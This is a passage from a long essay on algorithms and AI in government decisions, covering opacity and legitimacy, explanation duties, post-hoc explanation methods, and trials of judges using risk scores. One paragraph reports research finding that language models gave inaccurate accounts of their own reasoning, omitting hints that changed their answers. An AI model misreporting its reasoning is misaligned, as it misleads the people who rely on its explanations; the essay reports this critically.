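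Outsiders may find it hard to learn what part AI played in a rule. The law professor Bridget Dooling accepts that AI can legitimately help with rulemaking, according to the abstract of her paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). But agencies don't disclose which rules they used it for, and readers can't reliably detect it, so someone who wants to challenge a rule over its use of AI lacks the basic facts. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports growing concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend. Former federal officials also warn that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026).

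Requiring agencies to give more reasons may not be enough, because a language model can write those too. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) expects that if agencies' incentives stay the same, they will use AI to produce better-looking justifications for much the same decisions. He wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for results. Such reforms would help with pipeline safety, where people can count explosions, though years may pass before a disaster exposes a bad rule. They would also bring back the problem of choosing objectives, because somebody would have to decide which results matter.

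A rule that AI drafted still has to go out for public comment, which gives people a chance to object that they don't have with a threshold inside software. A pipeline engineer can write in to say that seven years between inspections is too long. But if the seven-year figure came from Gemini and no official compared it with five, the department has no reasoning of its own to reconsider and may ask Gemini to draft the reply.

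## Opacity and the legitimacy of public decisions

A decision is opaque when the people affected by it, or even the officials in charge, cannot follow the reasons for it. The democratic objection to automation is that a government can lose the right to enforce a decision if it is opaque, even if it is correct. For example, even if Gemini picked the right interval between pipeline inspections, companies would have to obey a rule that no official could give reasons for.

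In 2009, Washington, D.C., introduced a model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire. The model was complex, and the firm that developed it kept the details secret. Teachers who lost their jobs couldn't find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) quotes Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, who asked how anyone could justify using "a measure for which you are unable to provide an explanation".

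### Secrecy, technical knowledge and complexity

*Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity* (2016), Danaher's essay for SCL, a society of technology lawyers, uses the researcher Jenna Burrell's classification of opacity. People may be unable to follow a system because someone keeps it secret, because they lack the technical knowledge, or because the model is too complex for anyone to follow.

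Secrecy is in principle the easiest form of opacity to fix. Vendors hide how their systems work to protect trade secrets, and agencies do it to stop people from gaming them. A legislature could bar agencies from buying secret systems, though vendors and agencies would both resist. But publishing the code would not help most citizens, because they can't read it. Danaher suggests better public education in the long run and, in the meantime, independent experts to advise the people affected and regulators to license the systems.

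The third kind of opacity remains even after publishing a system and training people to understand it. A neural network sets its own internal weights, possibly billions of them, as it learns from examples. Lazar notes in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that researchers can describe in general how such a network operates but often can't say why a particular one works. The remedy is to use a simpler model, which may be less accurate.

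A system can be simple and still baffle the people it affects. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year to check whether they had been overpaid benefits. Suppose a fruit picker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, and correctly claims benefits only when out of work. Spreading the income evenly puts $1,000 in every fortnight, so the picker seems to have underreported earnings and gets a debt notice. Anyone could have spotted the mistake once they knew the rule. A complex model could make a similar mistake that no one could find.

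### From rule by experts to rule by algorithm

Danaher based his argument on one by the philosopher David Estlund about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund wanted to show where people end up if they judge governments only by results. In Danaher's version, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure produces them, and people should judge public decision procedures by those outcomes.
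2. In any society, some people know better than others how to reach those outcomes.
3. If so, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when those people have all or most of the authority.
4. Therefore, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when authority belongs to an elite who know best.

Estlund rejects this conclusion. He thinks a government may coerce people only if it can justify its procedures to them with reasons they can understand and could not reasonably reject. It is therefore not enough for experts to be right if they can't put their reasons into words or if other people can't follow those reasons.

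An algorithm can take the place of the elite in this argument, and the record of statistical rules against experts makes the second premise quite plausible for many forecasts. Danaher then raises the matching objection:

5. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
6. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
7. Therefore, reliance on algorithms threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

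Danaher calls opacity a threat to legitimacy rather than a decisive objection because he thinks results matter as well as procedures. A court that tortured witnesses would be unacceptable even if its verdicts were more accurate, and so would a court that treated everyone with respect but reached terrible verdicts. An automated system's accuracy can therefore add to its legitimacy while its opacity reduces it.

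Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. Amazon's software puts each new item on whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. This saves space and speeds up orders, and the workers know that is why it's done, but nobody can find anything without the software. He fears that a series of sensible-looking improvements will gradually put governments in the same position, with officials unable to understand the systems they use or work without them.

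The argument depends heavily on how much understanding the fifth premise requires. Danaher thinks citizens must be able to examine and criticise the factors a tax agency's software uses to pick out likely evaders. Knowing that the software picks them out isn't enough, but citizens don't have to understand every line of code.

### Why Danaher sees no easy way out

One response would be to stop governments using such systems. Danaher doubts that this is possible, because the technology is already everywhere and often goes unnoticed. He also thinks that stopping its use could be wrong, since a tax agency with too few staff may miss evasion that software would find, and public services lose the money. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky adds that automation can protect minorities from biased officials. He suspects that some people in the majority dislike automated profiling because human profilers would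 go easier on them. Danaher doesn't fully endorse this argument, since software can copy human biases, but he accepts that banning algorithms might make some procedures less fair.

The alternative is to keep the systems and find a way for people to understand them. Danaher first considers having a person review the output, but the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. Even if specialists can follow it, citizens and judges will have to take the specialists' word for it, which brings back rule by experts.

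He then considers drugs or implants that would improve people's thinking. These might raise ordinary citizens to the level of experts, but even the most capable person can't follow a calculation with billions of parts. Letting citizens record officials wouldn't help either, because a recording doesn't explain what the software did.

His last suggestion is to give everyone their own software assistant. Danaher objects that other people would have to build the assistants, and that users might simply obey them. In the mixed human-computer chess teams of the time, strong players could be a handicap because they second-guessed the machine too often. He concludes that the best hope may be to limit governments by law to systems that the ablest people can understand, and to find ways to bring everyone else up to that level, though he is not optimistic about the second part.

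The idea of personal assistants looks better now than it did in 2016. A chatbot can explain a published benefits rule in plain words, and a claimant who distrusts the answer can ask another chatbot or compare it with the rule itself. This reduces the opacity caused by a lack of technical knowledge. Chatbots don't help if the agency keeps the rule secret or if nobody can state it.

### Simple models

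Danaher's sixth premise assumes that useful algorithms are usually hard to understand. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed this in a 2019 paper, "Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions", where she urged people to use models they can understand. Her best-known example is a rule that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Florida, this rule was about as accurate as COMPAS.

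Defendants can check their own age and record against this rule in a minute. They can also see that it treats young men differently from young women, and ask whether a court should do that. A simple rule isn't necessarily fair, but it gives people something definite to object to. The four-level decision tree for German jobseekers, which found nearly as many people at risk as the full model, is further evidence that a model can be made understandable with little loss of performance.

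Rudin's argument applies to records made up of meaningful facts, such as age and previous offences, but much less to software that interprets images or free text. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media for support for terrorist groups. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* cites reports of 1,400 visa revocations in the first month and a half, and notes that the government didn't show students the evidence or explain how it was using the software. A three-line rule can't judge what a post means. The sixth premise is therefore weak for bail scores, where governments could choose a simple model, and stronger for systems that interpret what people write.

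### Whether human reasons are any clearer

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that critics hold software to a double standard. People often don't know why they made a decision, and they make up plausible reasons afterwards. A loan officer may refuse an applicant for being unshaven but sincerely believe the reason was a weak application. This description also fits the bail judges who seemed to weigh fewer factors than they claimed.

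Zerilli and colleagues still think people should have a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demands for the wrong kind. If Mary stays home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, that reason explains her choice without a description of her brain cells. An explanation of software should likewise give the main considerations and leave out the internal workings. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords wanted to delay some uses of neural networks until the systems could fully explain their decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that judges and doctors can't meet that standard either, and that requiring it could keep better tools out of the fields that need them most.

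Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that human reasoning is opaque but thinks its opacity differs from that of AI. Human thinking evolved slowly and works much the same way in everyone, so its failures are familiar. AI systems change quickly, differ from one another and may go wrong in new ways. Some of Hill's examples are extreme, such as a machine that turns the universe into paper clips. His more practical worry is that software will discriminate, and hide discrimination, in new ways.

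Hill overstates how uniform people are, since American judges gave widely different sentences for the same hypothetical cases. A better reason to demand more from software is that it affects many more cases than one judge does. Lazar points out that the head of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. A judge with a strange theory of crime affects one courtroom, and other judges may not share the theory. It is therefore reasonable to hold software that handles thousands of cases to a stricter standard, and the same standard should apply to a written policy that reaches as many people.

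### Whether government was ever easy to follow

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai extend the comparison from individuals to institutions. They describe legislatures, courts and agencies as running on "human algorithms", which are arguably more complex than digital ones and far from transparent. Committees also fall into groupthink, and officials get tired. *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), a short version published in The Regulatory Review, cites one researcher's estimate that about half of all organisational decisions fail. Coglianese and Lai conclude that officials should ask, case by case, which kind of algorithm will work better.

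A strict reading of Danaher's fifth premise has a serious problem. If a procedure is legitimate only when ordinary citizens can understand it, few tax codes would qualify. Danaher answers that relying on experts is a compromise that people should escape if they can, but he thereby concedes that governments can be legitimate while falling well short of the ideal.

Chomanski (2022) avoids the problem with a weaker premise. If people can't understand a decision or take an informed part in it, that is a reason to think the decision is less legitimate, and the government then has to justify going ahead. Legitimacy is therefore a matter of degree. On this view, Coglianese and Lai's question is good but incomplete, because asking only what works better assumes that only results matter.

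Chomanski also shows why it isn't enough for a system to be understandable in principle. A city that has to consult residents before changing a law could hold a meeting that is formally open to everyone but in a place only a helicopter can reach. Having to learn to read code is a similar barrier for someone with two jobs and no savings, who may also be the person most affected by an automated welfare decision. Most other voters have little reason to learn about a system they never expect to deal with. A government that only publishes its code therefore hasn't given most people a practical way to understand the system.

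Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only because governing opaquely violates the public's rights and rulers' duties to the public. Algorithms don't seem to have such duties in the same sense, so Volkov thinks that critics need a new argument against rule by algorithm.

The first part of this seems right, so critics should be able to name the duty that an opaque decision breaches. The second part matters less for the systems governments use today. Although IMPACT had no duties to anyone, the city that fired the teachers did, and buying a model didn't remove them.

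### What officials owe the people they decide about

Vredenburgh argues that large institutions have a duty to explain because people need explanations to look after themselves inside them. The paper opens with Josef K. from Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. He can't influence the rules, adjust his behaviour to them or show that the court has made a mistake. Vredenburgh calls these three abilities informed self-advocacy. They matter most in institutions that people can't realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and, in many cases, employers.

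People need to know a rule and the reasons for it to influence the rule or correct a mistake, but to plan ahead they need to know what tends to bring about the result they want, such as which kinds of financial behaviour make people more likely to repay a loan.

Vredenburgh argues that evidence of how a decision was made is often not enough, alone, for someone to challenge it. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants would not have known what to make of the score. To challenge it, they would need to know what the test was meant to measure and why the employer thought that mattered.

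The obvious objection to requiring explanations is that a short one may leave out what matters, a full one may be unreadable, and a personal one for every applicant would be very expensive. As a compromise, Vredenburgh proposes a general description of the rules and the reasons for them, with free expert help in using it. In the Robodebt case, one sentence about how the software averaged income would have shown thousands of people what to dispute.

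Lazar thinks officials owe explanations more to the political community than to the person affected. People who hold power need permission from those they govern, and citizens can't give or withdraw permission for something they can't see. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables by secret lottery and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders a stranger to pick up some rubbish. The town did choose this constable, but Lazar thinks the constable has no authority because nobody can confirm the appointment.

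On this view, a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out which rules a system applies, what evidence it uses, whether it treats like cases alike and who authorised it, although the government doesn't have to explain every decision to everyone. When a city fires teachers based on an unexplained score, parents and voters therefore have grounds for complaint, as do the teachers.

Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases, and for most kinds of explanation, individuals have no right to one, including for specific bureaucratic decisions. This is less of a problem for Lazar's position than for Vredenburgh's, because a government could have a duty to make its systems open to scrutiny without owing each applicant a personal explanation. American law may require even less. Coglianese and Lehr, in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance*, think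 an agency can satisfy legal demands for reasons by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning.

### Explanations generated after the fact

An agency that wants to keep a complex model can use other software to explain the model's decisions afterwards. One common method, SHAP, assigns each fact behind a prediction a share of that prediction. Suppose a benefits office's model puts the average claimant's chance of fraud at 10%. The estimate rises to 20% given only that a claimant has just moved house, to 30% given only that the claimant has an irregular income, and to 60% given both.

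SHAP credits each fact with the average amount it adds across every order in which the facts could be added. Moving house adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is 20. Irregular income adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 30. Together they account for the full 50-point rise.

The claimant now knows that irregular income counted for more than the move. But these figures don't show why irregular income suggests fraud, or whether the office should hold it against people who do seasonal work. They also don't show that the two factors together raised the estimate by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

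Another method, LIME, builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases close to the claimant's. Rudin objects that the imitation can't be completely faithful, because if it were, it could replace the original. If it matches the original's decision 90% of the time, then for one claimant in ten its reasoning would have led to the opposite result. Pamuk adds that someone has to choose which features of the original the imitation keeps, and that most people would need an expert to interpret it. That expert often works for the company that built the system.

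Counterfactual explanations are easier to read because they describe what would have changed the decision. Suppose a residence permit requires 100 points, and an applicant with 90 can earn one point for every $1,000 in savings or two for each further month in the country. The applicant would have qualified with another $10,000 in savings or five more months in the country, so either explanation is true. An office that gives only the first steers the applicant towards saving, and the applicant can't tell that there was a choice.

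Pamuk thinks a system that tells people how to get a different decision can increase the state's power over them even as it helps them. If a child-protection system told parents they could keep their child by moving house or having mental health treatment, they would probably obey, whether or not the advice made sense to them. A social worker might give the same advice, but the parents could ask why and argue.

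Language models can also answer follow-up questions, but their answers may not accurately describe what they did. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, its explanation described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In another Anthropic study that year, researchers slipped hints into questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and that of DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced these, but the results show that fluency is not evidence that an explanation is accurate. An agency would have to test its own system's explanations before relying on them.

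This counts against using Zerilli and colleagues' standard without checks. They are right that people want to know the main considerations behind a decision, not how the system works internally. But if the considerations given to a welfare claimant played no part in the decision, an appeal against them is wasted.

Explanations produced after a decision can still be useful. Lazar notes that changing only a person's race in the input can help show whether a system treats like cases alike. Auditors can also check whether a trivial change reverses a decision, or whether equally accurate models would have decided differently. These tests can expose a bad system, but they can't supply the reason for using one that passes, because that reason depends on what the system is for.

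Pamuk therefore wants governments to justify the whole system by explaining what they chose to optimise and why, how well the system achieves that goal, and who gains and loses. Washington could have published how often IMPACT's ratings of the same teacher changed from year to year, and which schools lost the most staff. Officials can give this justification even when nobody can explain how the system made any single prediction, and voters can judge it without knowing any computer science.

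Bax's colleagues would still not have known why they lost their jobs. How much this matters depends on what the decision does to a person. When a model only chooses whose tax return to audit, an inspector then looks at the evidence, and the taxpayer can respond to it. Justifying the system as a whole seems enough in that case. When the score itself leads to dismissal or jail, the person has no other evidence to respond to, so the government should use a rule that it can state.

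### What people accept

Surveys can show whether the public regards automated decisions as legitimate, but not whether they actually are legitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that researchers often confuse the two. People can be wrong about who deserves their trust. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out.

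People tend to accept software as an adviser more readily than as a replacement. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a 2020 experiment in Germany by Starke and Lünich. Participants saw AI as less legitimate than human decision makers overall, but more legitimate when it supported people than when it replaced them. They consistently considered fully autonomous decisions illegitimate.

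Efficiency may increase trust in government without making people feel in control. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,201 people recruited online read scenarios about AI in tax administration, welfare and bail. They rated their trust in government and their agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government". Scenarios that stressed efficiency raised trust but lowered the sense of control. Scenarios that stressed risks, such as decisions that people couldn't understand or reverse, lowered both. The typical participant spent six and a half minutes on the survey, so the results reflect first impressions of imaginary cases rather than the views of people who have lost a benefit.

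Acceptance also depends on whom a system favours. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) found broad support for hiring and bail algorithms that ignored group membership and broad opposition to ones that favoured privileged groups. Participants disagreed, largely along political and racial lines, about algorithms that favoured historically disadvantaged groups.

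Most people will never be harmed by a particular system, which may make them too tolerant of its mistakes. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a nationally representative sample of Finns said border software could reasonably flag very high numbers of innocent travellers while looking for criminals and terrorists. Finns trust their government more than most people do, so people in other countries might accept fewer. But even the support of a large majority wouldn't settle what the state owes to the travellers it wrongly stops.

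People can also be too suspicious of algorithms. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes how people often prefer human forecasters even though algorithms generally do better. That preference is a mistake if only accuracy matters, but less clearly so if people object to algorithms for another reason, such as not being able to argue with them.

Governments have practical reasons to care about legitimacy, because people are less willing to cooperate with a system they think is illegitimate. Public disapproval can also force officials to change a system or drop it. But Stone and Mittelstadt warn that people become less critical of institutions as they get used to them. A welfare office might win acceptance for a score it has never explained just by using it for ten years.

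## Whether human review of the system's output works

Governments that worry about automated decisions often compromise by having software recommend and a person decide. A judge sees a risk score before setting bail, for example, or a caseworker sees a suggested training course before choosing one. This arrangement is meant to reduce errors, because the person should catch the software's mistakes, and to make somebody responsible for the result. Responsibility matters even to people who doubt that human review reduces errors. In a talk titled *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Imai (2025) noted that people still make many important decisions, even when they make them badly, because "we may want to hold someone, rather than something, accountable".

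McAfee rejected the compromise of human review, arguing that experts make an algorithm's output worse when they correct it. The mid-Atlantic bail study supported this claim for about 90% of judges, although a few seemed to do better than the algorithm.

### Two ways for a reviewer to fail

A reviewer can reject a right recommendation or accept a wrong one, which researchers call over-reliance or automation bias. Suppose software gets 80 of 100 benefit claims right. An official checks them all and corrects 10 of the 20 mistakes, but also changes 15 of the 80 correct decisions. The official has changed 25 decisions and looks conscientious, but only 75 claims are now right, down from 80.

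Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and d the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer spoils. If all errors are equally bad, review helps only when

e × c > (1 − e) × d

If the software is wrong 20% of the time, human review reduces errors only if the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects is more than four times the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, it must be more than nineteen times as large. A reviewer whose skill stays the same can therefore go from helping to doing harm as the software improves.

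To work out c or d, an agency needs to know the right answers as well as how often its staff override the software, which is why much of the research takes place in laboratories. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment in which people changed their predictions of reoffending in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, by Green and Chen, advice made people's predictions more accurate, but people still did much worse than the algorithm alone. In a third, by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

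### Admissions officers and child-protection workers

Another way to detect over-reliance is to vary the recommendation and see whether the decision changes with it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind at a selective American university. The researchers trained two models on slightly different records of past admissions. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officer would see.

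Officers did not admit meaningfully more of the applicants who happened to get the higher of two possible scores, as they would have if they had deferred to the score. This held even when the two scores were far apart. The result is reassuring about over-reliance, but officers who ignored the scores completely would have produced the same result. Every officer saw a score from one model or the other, so the experiment can't show whether having a score improved admissions.

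Child protection offers better evidence that reviewers can tell when to distrust software. Some American agencies use software to score calls to their child-abuse hotlines, and staff then decide which ones to investigate. In one study that Lee and colleagues summarise, workers were less likely to follow the software when the displayed score was a wrong estimate of the risk, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases went forward was 9%, compared with the 20% that the software alone would have produced. A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were more accurate, but the first study suggests that at least some of the overrides were justified.

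### A randomised trial with judges

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, describe what they believe was the first randomised field trial of a risk score with judges. It took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and assigned cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and the judge received a printout of the Public Safety Assessment only if the number was even. The printout scored the defendant's risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a violent one. It also recommended either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases a defendant who promises to return. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job or family.

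Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 of these cases. Judges who saw the software's recommendation made the same choice as the software 75.5% of the time, compared with 69.9% for judges who hadn't seen it. Most of the agreement would have happened without the recommendation, so the 75.5% figure alone overstates how much judges relied on it.

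The records can't show which people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. The researchers had to deal with this problem, known as selective labels, to find out whether the score reduced errors. The table uses Imai and colleagues' counts to show what happened in each group.

| Out of every 1,000 cases | Judge didn't see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 524 | 531 |
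| Signature bond, new crime | 224 | 213 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |

Judges were chosen at random to see the score, so the two groups of defendants should be alike. About the same number in each would have behaved well on a signature bond, although that number is unknown. Judges who saw the score gave signature bonds to 7 more of these people per 1,000 cases, so they must have demanded cash needlessly from 7 fewer. They also released 11 fewer people who went on to commit a crime.

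Differences this small could easily be due to chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in error rates. But the raw counts have a margin of uncertainty of roughly 70 errors per 1,000 cases in either direction, so they don't rule out a modest benefit or harm.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results after a two-year follow-up. Judges responded to high scores. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond if the judge saw the score, compared with 58% if the judge didn't. Yet 28% of all defendants whose judges saw the score committed a new crime, compared with 27% of the others. Time in jail and the measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

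Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the score was bad at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. The other is that cash bail hardly affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently depending on the judge's decision. If so, even a perfect forecast and a perfect reviewer could have prevented very little crime. The error rates don't capture this because they count cash bail as correct for anyone who would have offended on a signature bond, even if they would also have offended on cash bail.

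### The judge alone and the score alone

The software never decided a case in the trial, but the researchers could still compare it with the judges because every defendant had a score. Only disagreements affect the comparison, since when judge and software agree, they are both right or both wrong. In the 943 cases that judges decided without the score, the software recommended cash bail for 195 people to whom the judge gave a signature bond, and the records show how those people behaved. In another 89 cases the judge demanded cash and the software would not have, and nobody knows what those people would have done on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated a range of possible results, using assumptions from the most to the least favourable to the software, and narrowed it using the cases in which judges did see the score.

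Even on the assumption most favourable to the software, it needlessly required cash bail more often than the judges did. It also made significantly more errors overall when the outcome was violent crime. A longer 2024 draft of the paper calculated how the choice between the software and the judges depends on the weight given to each kind of error. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the judges if needlessly requiring cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive, and they did not favour the software at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. Llama 3, a language model now well out of date, was also harsher than the judges when given the same facts as the score.

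In the New York research, by contrast, an algorithm did better than judges, but the researchers built a more sophisticated model and compared it with judges who released the same share of defendants. In Dane County, the recommendations combined risk scores with local policy choices and called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges working alone required it in 25%. The software's poor result therefore partly reflects a disagreement about how much risk to accept, and a more lenient threshold might have done better.

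### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia provides many years of evidence on how judges use risk scores. The state voted to abolish parole in 1994. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, reports that Virginia adopted risk assessment to control prison costs. It aimed to send fewer nonviolent offenders to prison, to make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. Courts began using the tool in the early 2000s. *Judging Risk* reports that by 2016 the tool rated 46% of the people it assessed as low-risk, which made them eligible for a punishment other than jail or prison.

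Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia judges changed their sentencing in response to a risk assessment tool, but with no detectable gain in public safety or drop in imprisonment. Their 2019 working paper compared offenders just on either side of the tool's low-risk cutoff, who were nearly identical except for the recommendation. Those who just qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Yet judges granted an alternative punishment to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended one, and they seemed to use the scores less over time. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to such tools, also found that Virginia's judges varied widely in whether and how they followed the tool.

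Many of the overrides spared young people, whom judges tend to consider less to blame. Young defendants get high scores because age is one of the best predictors of crime. After judges began using the tool, young defendants' chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Much of this leniency would count as error if judges were assessed on accuracy alone.

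Other overrides are harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the score had the most influence, partly because judges were more lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found a similar pattern in bail decisions. Judges varied in how closely they followed recommendations, and recommending lenient bail widened the gap in how often Black and white defendants with identical scores received it.

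A score can also change how much blame a judge expects. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for them than locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended. The state's separate score for sex offenders could justify longer sentences for high-risk people but not shorter ones for anyone else, yet sentences fell on average after courts adopted it. One possible explanation is that a low score protected the judge from criticism if the person reoffended. If so, this would weaken the compromise's second promise, because a judge who can point to the score carries less of the responsibility.

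Under-use of risk scores seems to be a bigger problem in American courts than over-reliance on them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found frequent overrides and little sign that judges treat scores as a shortcut. They also cite a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies in which risk tools were associated with small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending. More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias, so the analysis is weak evidence against the null result from Dane County.

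### When a team beats both of its members

Research outside the courts covers many more kinds of task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments with doctors, students, online workers and others. It compared each team of a person and an AI system with the person alone, and then with whichever of the two did better alone. Its successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), was published in October 2026 and covers 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

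| Team compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI advice usually helped people, but a person and an AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. AI agents carried out the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so it probably contains some mistakes. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Still, it agrees with the earlier analysis even though the two share almost no studies.

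The averages combine tasks with very different results. In one set of experiments in the 2024 analysis, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In another task, identifying birds in photographs, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with its help. Across all the experiments, teams beat the person by 0.46 when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

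Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This makes sense, because someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one will correct few of the AI's mistakes and change many of its right answers to wrong ones. But the Dane County judges were an exception. They did better than the score they were given, yet seeing it did not detectably improve their decisions.

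These results have different implications for different organisations. For example, a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge can expect good AI advice to improve the doctor's decisions. A hospital that is free to choose, cares only about the measured result and has AI that outperforms the doctor should probably let the AI decide alone. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, so requiring human review of every decision will increasingly reduce accuracy.

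### When review gives cover to a bad system

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveys 41 laws, bills, guidelines, court cases and manuals that call for human oversight, and argues that such rules can also do political harm. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk AI system. Washington State lets agencies use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions only if a person meaningfully reviews those decisions.

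Lawmakers adopt rules requiring human review because they think the software is too error-prone or too rigid to decide alone. Green argues that most research shows people can't reliably correct the software, so the rules don't solve that problem. They do make the software look safe enough to use, so an agency may adopt a system that it would otherwise have had to repair or reject. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision.

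Suppose a welfare office is afraid to let a fraud score stop payments automatically, so it hires reviewers, who spend two minutes on each file and approve 98% of the stops. Claimants are hardly better off than they would be under full automation, but the office can now say that a person made every decision.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the proposed form of human review works. The agency couldn't use the system until the public had reviewed and approved that justification. A system that violates fundamental rights would fail this test however many people checked its output. Green doesn't conclude that governments should ban algorithms or let them decide without human reviewers.

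The Dane County trial and the meta-analyses support Green's claim that nobody should assume review works. They give less support to the fear that officials will approve whatever the software recommends, at least in courts, where judges often rejected its recommendations. The child-protection studies also show that some reviewers catch mistakes. This is compatible with Green's proposal, which requires evidence about each system. The main weakness of that proposal, and of Wang and colleagues', is that existing practices don't have to pass the same test.

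### Dividing the cases

An agency can let software decide some cases and people decide others, instead of having a person check everything. Suppose 700 of 1,000 benefit claims are routine and 300 are unusual. The software gets 98% of the routine claims and 70% of the unusual ones right, while an official gets 94% of the routine claims and 85% of the unusual ones right.

| Who decides | Routine claims right | Unusual claims right | Total |
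|---|---|---|---|
| Software decides all | 686 | 210 | 896 |
| Official decides all | 658 | 255 | 913 |
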